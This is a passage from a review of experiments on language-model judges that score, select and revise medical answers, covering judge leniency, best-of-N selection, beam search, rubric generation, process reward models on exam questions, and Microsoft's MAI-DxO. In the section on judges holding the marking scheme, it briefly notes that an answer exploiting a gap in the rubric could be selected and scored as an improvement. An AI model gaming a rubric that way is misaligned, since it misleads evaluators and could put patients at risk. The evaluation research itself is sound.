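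*CLExEval* (Ajmal, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest reason for caution. Two models diagnosed 40 rare cases, each in five versions with progressively fewer clues. A panel scored the answers from 0 to 1 on seven criteria, and the researchers collected 142 failures that had scored 0.25 or less. Four judges then scored these failures after being given the correct diagnosis. The table shows how often they gave a passing score of at least 0.75.

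| Judge | Failures approved (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 56.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.7 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical model | 100.0 |

GPT-4o-mini, the best judge, approved nearly half of the failures overall, but the rate depended on the type of failure. It passed 15.5% of the wrong diagnoses and 97.0% of the failures in differential reasoning, which means weighing the other conditions that could explain the symptoms. It usually detected when a diagnosis differed from the one in its prompt, but rarely detected when a fluent list of alternatives made no medical sense.

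These judges are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and two of the four panel members were interns. HuatuoGPT-o1 scored its own answers 0.096 higher than the other judges did, and GPT-4o-mini scored its own 0.051 higher, but these gaps don't correct for how lenient each judge is in general. In the German flashcard study, four of five judges accepted more of their own answers than unrelated judges did, but that comparison doesn't correct for leniency either. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic self-preference with stronger judges.

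Stronger models also missed fewer dangerous answers than physicians did in *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026). Pairs of specialists made their own diagnoses for 300 cases from a South African hospital study, then scored 330 diagnoses by models and ward doctors. A panel of Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 scored the same diagnoses. The researchers counted a severe error when specialists gave a diagnosis 1 or 2 out of 5 for patient safety and another scorer rated it at least three points higher. The model panel made this error on 4.2% of the risky diagnoses, compared with 16.7% for other physicians who re-scored a sample.

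That doesn't establish that the models were safer than physicians. The second group of physicians saw only 30 diagnoses, so their 16.7% represents at most five errors. The model panel was also strict. It could make a severe error on a diagnosis that the specialists had rated 2 only by giving it a 5, and it rarely gave 5s. Strictness is reasonable in a safety check, but it doesn't show that the panel could recognise dangerous diagnoses.

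The specialists' scores weren't perfect either. In one case, they marked a diagnosis as risky for omitting tuberculosis, although the diagnosis included it. In another, they considered the patient's age, which the models hadn't received.

### From agreement to choosing an answer

The judges in these studies did best when they could check an answer against a supplied fact, such as a flashcard's answer or a clinic's guidance, and worse on questions of professional judgement or local knowledge. Rouillard and colleagues likewise found the closest agreement on the main diagnosis and the weakest on the differential diagnosis. But a system choosing a reply for a patient doesn't usually have the correct diagnosis. The judges in the German flashcard study, the South African study and *CLExEval* all did, so their results probably overstate how well the same models would judge a live question. The Mayo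 Clinic's arrangement is more realistic, because a live system can also look up approved guidance.

Agreement with physicians is also weak evidence that a judge can tell close candidates apart. Philipp and colleagues calculated kappa separately for each generator, across questions, so a high value doesn't guarantee a high within-prompt correlation.

Allowing a margin of error hides the problem further. Suppose physicians give two lists of possible diagnoses 5 and 4, because only the first contains the correct diagnosis. A judge that gives them 4 and 5 is within one point on both lists, so it agrees with the physicians by Buckley and colleagues' measure, but it would choose the wrong list. Rouillard and colleagues adjusted their panel's scores to the specialists' scale and got much closer agreement, but their method never reverses the order of two scores, so it wouldn't correct a wrong choice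 either.

The German hospital audit asked judges to choose between two texts about the same patient. Four clinicians compared 35 pairs of discharge summaries, one by a person and one by a model, on five criteria. The model judge, GPT-OSS-120B, chose a different winner from the clinicians in 42% of the comparisons (95% confidence interval 27% to 58%), even though few of them seem to have been close. The clinicians preferred the human-written summary 85% of the time, and the judge did so 66% of the time. Part of that gap reflects the judge's bias toward model-written text, which wouldn't matter if one model had written both summaries.

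None of these studies asked physicians to rank several answers from one model to the same question. A team following Buckley and colleagues' protocol could add this ranking to the third step and count how often the judge and the physicians put the same answer first.

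## When selection makes clinical answers more accurate

A judge that often disagrees with physicians can still improve a system's answers if its picks are better on average than random ones. But an answer can be better by the rubric without being more accurate. Suppose two replies to the patient with chest pain both wrongly diagnose indigestion, but one also lists warning signs and explains them clearly. Choosing that reply raises the rubric score without correcting the diagnosis.

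The experiments below measured rubric scores, diagnostic accuracy (the share of patients whose condition the system names correctly), or exam accuracy (the share of multiple-choice questions it answers correctly). A gain on one measure doesn't guarantee a gain on another.

### Choosing among free-text answers

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* provides the most direct test of rubric-based selection on medical questions. Two small generators, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote up to 40 answers to each of 200 medical and 200 scientific questions. Two larger judges, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored every answer, and a program selected each judge's highest-scoring answer. GPT-OSS-120B then graded the selected answer against the question's rubric, so the results are rubric scores on a 100-point scale, not counts of correct diagnoses.

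The selected answer scored higher than a single answer in all 32 settings, which combined two generators, two judges, two subjects (medicine and science) and four numbers of candidates (4, 8, 20 and 40). Across both subjects, the mean gain was 7.8 points with four candidates and 17.2 points with 40. The average candidate was about as good as a single answer however many there were, so the gain came from the judges' choices.

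The gain also grew about as fast as theory predicts. In the normal model described earlier, it is roughly

gain = ρ · σ · m_N,

where ρ is the within-prompt correlation, σ is the spread in quality among candidates for the same question, and m_N is the expected highest value of N draws from a standard normal distribution. That value is 1.03 for four draws and 2.16 for 40, so the gain should be 2.1 times as large with 40 candidates. It was 2.2 times as large. Over-optimisation would have slowed the growth, and there is no sign of it here.

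The judges also helped in two other ways. In *revision*, the generator writes one answer, and the judge reads it with the rubric and picks one to three general hints from a list of eight, such as checking factual claims or covering every part of the request. In a separate call without the rubric, the judge turns those hints into specific feedback, and the generator rewrites the answer once. On average, the rewritten answers scored higher than the first drafts in every setting tested. The smallest of the eight gains was 1.1 points and the largest 22.8. Feedback from Qwen3-30B-A3B always helped more than feedback from GPT-OSS-20B when the generator and subject were the same. Where revision works well, it takes much less compute than writing and judging 40 answers, because it needs only two judge calls and one rewrite.

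In *beam search*, the generator proposes several versions of the next line, the judge scores each unfinished answer, and the program keeps the best ones and extends them. The table shows the rubric scores on the medical questions.

| Generator | Judge | One answer | 4 versions, keep 1 | 8 versions, keep 2 | 20 versions, keep 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GPT-OSS-20B | 26.4 | 30.7 | 36.4 | 44.9 |
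| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 26.4 | 38.1 | 46.4 | 52.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | 52.2 | 46.4 | 55.6 | 60.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 52.2 | 53.0 | 61.9 | 66.0 |

Enlarging the search always raised scores, but a small search could score lower than a single answer. On the scientific questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.1 with a single answer and lower with beam search, between 40.5 and 54.8 across all six combinations of judge and search size. Judging a partial answer is presumably harder than judging a complete one, and the program can't recover a promising opening once it has dropped it.

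The table also suggests that having a larger model write the answer may be a simpler way to improve it. With the largest search and the better judge, the 1.5-billion-parameter generator scored 52.3, practically the same as a single answer from the 8-billion-parameter one. Both judges were larger than either generator, and a model good enough to choose the answer may write a better one itself in a single call. The paper compares selected answers with a single answer, the average candidate and the best candidate, but not with an answer written by the judge. The gains therefore show that a larger model can help a smaller one, but they are little evidence of how much a strong model would gain from choosing among its own answers, where there is less room for improvement.

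### When the judge has the marking scheme

According to the paper's appendix, the rubrics for selecting and grading answers in these experiments contain the same criteria, but the judge and GPT-OSS-120B score answers in different formats.

The same rubric is used to select an answer and then to score it, as if a tutor with the marking scheme chose which of a student's 40 exam papers to hand in. This is a fair test of whether a judge can apply a rubric, but it can't reveal the harm from a bad rubric, because an answer that exploits a gap in the rubric does well at both steps. In the earlier sildenafil example, the dangerous reply could be selected and still count as an improvement.

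A clinic would have no such rubric for a new patient's question, so a model would have to write one. *ClinAlign* (2026) does this by turning general principles into 7 to 20 checkable criteria for each medical question. *Baichuan-M2* (2025) trained a model to write rubrics and reports that they matched experts' rubrics 92.7% of the time on 100 cases. This test was much easier than the one in which Chen and colleagues measured coverage of about 50% for their retrieval-based rubrics. GPT-4.1 counted two criteria as a match if they served the same general purpose, so a criterion about drug safety in general might match one about a particular drug interaction.

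A revision experiment by Chen and colleagues gives some idea of how useful a rubric is. Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 254 HealthBench questions once. Llama-3.3-70B compared each answer with a rubric and listed edits, such as adding a warning about a drug interaction. The smaller model then made only those edits. A separate judge scored the answers before and after revision on the physicians' original criteria, whichever rubric had guided the edits.

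| Guide for the revision | Score before | Score after | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric, the model's own critique | 59.0 | 64.4 | 5.5 |
| Rubric written by GPT-4o | 59.0 | 65.7 | 6.7 |
| Retrieval-based rubric | 59.0 | 68.2 | 9.2 |
| Physicians' rubric | 58.9 | 74.1 | 15.2 |

Only the last row resembles the selection experiments, because the same rubric is used to guide the answers and to mark them. Replacing the physicians' rubric with a generated one reduced the gain from 15.2 points to at most 9.2. Critique with no rubric gained 5.5 points, so the physicians' rubric added 9.7 points and the best generated rubric, which was retrieval-based, added 3.7, or about 38% as much.

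If selection loses a similar share, the 17.2-point gain from choosing among 40 candidates would be much smaller in a clinic. That is only a guess, because revision and selection may depend on the rubric differently. A reviser needs to know what is missing from an answer, while a selector only needs enough criteria to rank the candidates.

The 9.2-point gain is still better evidence of improvement than the larger gains from selection, because the model that wrote the rubrics did not have the physicians' criteria. The gain was largest in accuracy and completeness and smaller in communication. But it was also measured with a rubric, and no physician checked whether the revised advice was safer.

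### Exam questions and the majority vote

Exam questions have known answers, so researchers can use them to test whether selection improves accuracy and whether it does better than counting votes. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *MedPRMBench* with a judge that had already done very well at finding medical errors.

The researchers built a benchmark of medical solutions with planted mistakes of 14 kinds, such as an altered number, an invented test result or an omitted safety check. Eighty-six physicians reviewed the solutions. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 6,870 separate questions to estimate the probability that each step in a solution is correct. Its macro-F1 was 86.6%, compared with 75.4% for the best general-purpose model, GPT-5.4, which had no such training.

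For the selection test, three 8-billion-parameter generators each wrote 64 solutions to every question in two medical exam sets, MedQA (1,273 questions) and MedMCQA (4,183). Each solution's score was the lowest probability the judge gave any of its steps. The table shows the percentage of questions each method answered correctly.

| Generator | Exam set | Majority voting | Best-of-64 | Weighted voting |
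|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MedQA | 75.1 | 73.1 | 76.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MedMCQA | 62.6 | 61.2 | 62.9 |
| Meerkat-8B | MedQA | 75.8 | 70.1 | 76.0 |
| Meerkat-8B | MedMCQA | 62.7 | 60.5 | 63.2 |
| UltraMedical-8B | MedQA | 78.0 | 78.8 | 79.1 |
| UltraMedical-8B | MedMCQA | 66.2 | 65.7 | 66.8 |

Letting the judge choose alone did worse than majority voting in five of six settings, by 1.6 points on average across all questions. Weighting the votes by the judge's scores did better than plain voting in all six, but by only 0.2 to 1.1 points. Only the largest gain, 14 questions out of 1,273, was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In total, the judge scored more than a million solutions to gain about 85 correct answers.

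One likely reason the detector chose so badly, despite being good at finding errors, is that it had learned to find planted errors, and the mistakes that generators make on their own may look different. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. The scoring rule may also have contributed. A wrong solution that is worded confidently throughout has no weak-looking step, so it can score higher than a correct solution with one hesitantly worded line. With 64 candidates, there are many chances for this to happen.

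The judge also detected some types of error much more reliably than others, which matters for patients. It caught 97.5% of the steps with altered quantities, but only 68.8% of those with missed safety checks and 53.4% of those with skipped prerequisites. A wrong number appears in the text, whereas detecting a missing allergy check requires knowledge that the check was needed.

Exam accuracy can also hide such faults. In one example from the benchmark, the solution includes an invented blood test result and uses it in later steps, but still reaches the correct diagnosis, an ovarian tumour called an immature teratoma. That answer would get full marks on an exam, but a doctor reading it would be given false evidence along with the right diagnosis.

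### A judge that can look things up

A judge that can search medical sources might succeed where one relying on memory fails. In *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such a judge, Med-TIV, from Llama-3.1-8B. While checking a solution, it can write a search query, read passages from medical textbooks and research abstracts, and search again before giving a verdict. The team trained it by trial and error, rewarding verdicts that matched the known label. They dropped training examples that the judge always got right or always got wrong, because it could learn nothing from them.

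The table shows accuracy on MedQA with up to 32 candidate solutions per question. The last column gives the accuracy when the program discards the solutions the judge rejects and takes a majority vote among the rest.

| Generator | One answer | Majority voting | Best-of-32 | Vote among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.0 | 66.4 | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| AlphaMed-7B | 71.0 | 74.2 | 75.0 | 75.7 |
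| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.2 | 75.3 | 75.6 | 76.0 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the filtered vote beat the plain vote by 8.9 percentage points, the largest gain over voting in any of these medical tests. The paper's headline improvement of 23.5% is a relative gain over a single answer, equal to 14.3 percentage points. The gain over voting was only 1.4 points for AlphaMed-7B and 0.7 points, or nine questions, for Qwen2.5-32B.

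The three generators started 12 points apart and finished within one point of each other, which suggests that the judge's knowledge determined their final accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B, which the team used to build the judge, answers 70.9% of these questions correctly without help, compared with 61.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. Much of the large gain may therefore come from the judge's greater knowledge, and the same judge helped little when the generator already had as much knowledge.

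The results from Zhang and colleagues agree with those from MedPRMBench better than the two studies' summaries suggest. In MedPRMBench, majority voting already answered 75% to 78% of MedQA questions correctly, and the judge's scores added only 0.2 to 1.1 points. Zhang and colleagues found a similarly small gain from judging once voting reached about 75%. Small judges helped a lot only when the generator was weak.

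Search accounted for only a small part of the improvement. In a separate comparison, training the judge without search raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 8.6 points, and adding search raised it by another 0.9. For AlphaMed-7B, the figures were 5.1 and 1.0 points. On this exam, search added 12 or 13 correct answers, too few to support the paper's description of it as "essential". Search might help more with questions about recent drugs or local guidelines, which are rare on a licensing exam. But the judge would need sources that cover these topics, and the team notes that its collection may lack recent findings and regional guidance.

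On MedXpertQA, a much harder exam, selection raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 12.2% to 16.0%, but the system still got 84% of the questions wrong.

### One model in five roles

In Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO, one model plays several parts and checks its own work. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested the system on 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Each case begins with a summary of two or three sentences. The system can then request information about the patient, order tests or give one final diagnosis. A second model has the case file and reveals only what the system requests.

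The diagnosing model takes five roles:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them.
- Dr. Challenger looks for contradictory evidence and proposes tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little.
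- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

The five then agree on the next action. None of them scores finished answers against a rubric to pick a winner, so this isn't best-of-N selection. Dr. Challenger comes closest to a judge, but criticises a diagnosis while the system can still order another test. That is more like revision, with the important difference that the criticism can lead to new facts about the patient. (The researchers also combine several model responses in some versions, which is nearer to selection.)

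Comparing the system with the same model on its own is more informative than the comparison with physicians that made it famous. The table uses OpenAI's o3 throughout. Costs are estimates for doctors' visits and tests and don't include computing.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct (%) | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20.0 | $2,963 |
| o3 with a short prompt | 78.6 | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, lower-cost version | 79.9 | $2,397 |
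| MAI-DxO, most accurate version | 85.5 | $7,184 |

Most of MAI-DxO's lead over physicians comes from o3 itself. The lower-cost version of MAI-DxO solved only about four more cases than plain o3, but it cut the cost by more than two thirds. The most accurate version solved about 21 more cases than plain o3 at a slightly lower cost. MAI-DxO raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across models from several companies.

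These gains don't isolate the effect of the roles, because plain o3 received a deliberately minimal prompt, with instructions for asking questions and ordering tests but little advice on strategy. A single model told to consider alternatives and avoid wasteful tests might have closed part of the gap. The researchers also had access to 248 of the 304 cases while developing the system and kept only the latest 56 hidden.

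The grading looks sound. An o3 judge compared each diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale and counted it as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment. Having the published diagnosis should reduce the risk of self-preference when o3 grades a system built on o3. Physicians on the team regraded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the judge on five, four of which the judge had graded too strictly.

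Newer results appeared in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was 83% accurate on the journal cases, compared with 36% for general physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) also led with the comparison to general physicians. A Korean news report, *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), cites TechCrunch's objection that specialists or teams would normally handle cases this hard. The objection is fair, but even a comparison with specialists wouldn't show how much the five roles add to the model.

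### Five conditions for a real gain

Selection is most likely to make clinical answers more accurate when five conditions hold. The table shows how well the experiments in this section support each one.

| Condition | Direct clinical evidence |
|---|---|
| At least one candidate is right | Yes, on exam questions |
| The judge can separate candidates for the same patient | Mixed, and none based on physicians' rankings |
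| The judge has information that the generator lacked | Yes, though search itself has added little |
| The gain exceeds majority voting at equal cost | None with matched computing costs |
| An independent measure confirms the gain | Yes for exams, partial for free text, none for patients' health |

Selection can improve accuracy only when at least one candidate answer is right. The filtered vote for Qwen2.5-7B beat plain voting by 8.9 points, so for at least 8.9% of questions the candidates included a right answer that plain voting missed. Multiple choice makes this condition easy to meet, because a generator guessing blindly among four options would almost certainly pick the right one at least once in 32 attempts. In a free-text answer, a model that has never come across a rare disease won't name it by luck. Before choosing a judge, a clinic could have physicians check how often at least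 one candidate is acceptable. If this is rare, the clinic needs a better generator.

The judges that had the marking scheme could clearly tell better candidate answers from worse ones, at least as measured by another model. The MedPRMBench judge could not do this reliably enough to choose an answer alone. More powerful judges may instead raise too many false alarms. GPT-5.4 caught 79.0% of the faulty steps in that benchmark but accepted only 74.3% of the sound ones. If its mistakes were independent, only about 5% of flawless ten-step solutions would pass without an objection. A system that rejected every solution with a flagged step would then discard nearly all of its good candidates, although comparing the number or seriousness of the objections might still work.

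Accuracy improved most when the judge had the rubric, which is also the kind of information a clinic is least likely to have. A more knowledgeable judge and retrieval-based rubrics also helped. New information matters most when the same model writes and judges the answers, because the judge then has the same gaps as the generator.

The closest test of that case is a second version of Med-TIV, which Zhang and colleagues trained from Qwen2.5-7B, the same model that wrote the answers. It raised accuracy to 72.4%, compared with 66.4% for majority voting. (The paper gives an identical figure for best-of-32 with the Llama judge, so one of the two may be an error.) The result suggests that a model can learn to judge answers it can't reliably produce. But this judge had two rounds of training on labelled solutions and could search for evidence, so it was no longer the same model as the generator.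 It also didn't use a rubric.

Other studies include different parts of the direct test. MAI-DxO uses one model in every role but does not use a rubric to choose between finished answers. In *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning*, three frontier models grade their own and each other's answers alongside an expert, using rubrics that a second clinician has reviewed. This is close to the direct test, but it covers only five tasks, chosen for their difficulty, and tests grading rather than selection. None of these experiments has one unmodified model write several clinical answers, choose among them with a rubric it could have in practice, and submit the choice to physicians.

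Both exam studies compare methods using the same number of candidate answers, which leaves out the compute used for judging. With Qwen2.5-7B, judging would probably still beat voting if both used the same compute. With only four candidates, Med-TIV reached 72.1% on MedQA, well above the 66.4% from voting among 32. If judging a candidate takes c times as much compute as writing one, Med-TIV uses as much compute as writing 4 + 4c candidates, which is less than the vote's 32 when c is below 7. For stronger generators, a gain of about one point may not justify the extra compute.

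Free-text answers can't be combined by a simple vote, so selection has to be compared with other ways of spending the same money. A clinic could pay for one answer from a larger model, one round of revision or more reasoning before the first answer. The experiments on free text compared selection with a single answer from the same small generator, which is easier to beat than any of these alternatives.

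Exam keys and published diagnoses are independent measures of accuracy because the judge had no part in setting them. The physicians' criteria in the revision experiment are nearly as independent, though a model applied them. The selection experiments on free text lack an independent measure because the judge and the grader shared a rubric. For treatment plans, the measure would have to be physicians' blinded verdicts or, better, patient outcomes. According to the Korean report, Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston have begun a study of MAI-DxO with real patients in emergency and hospital care.
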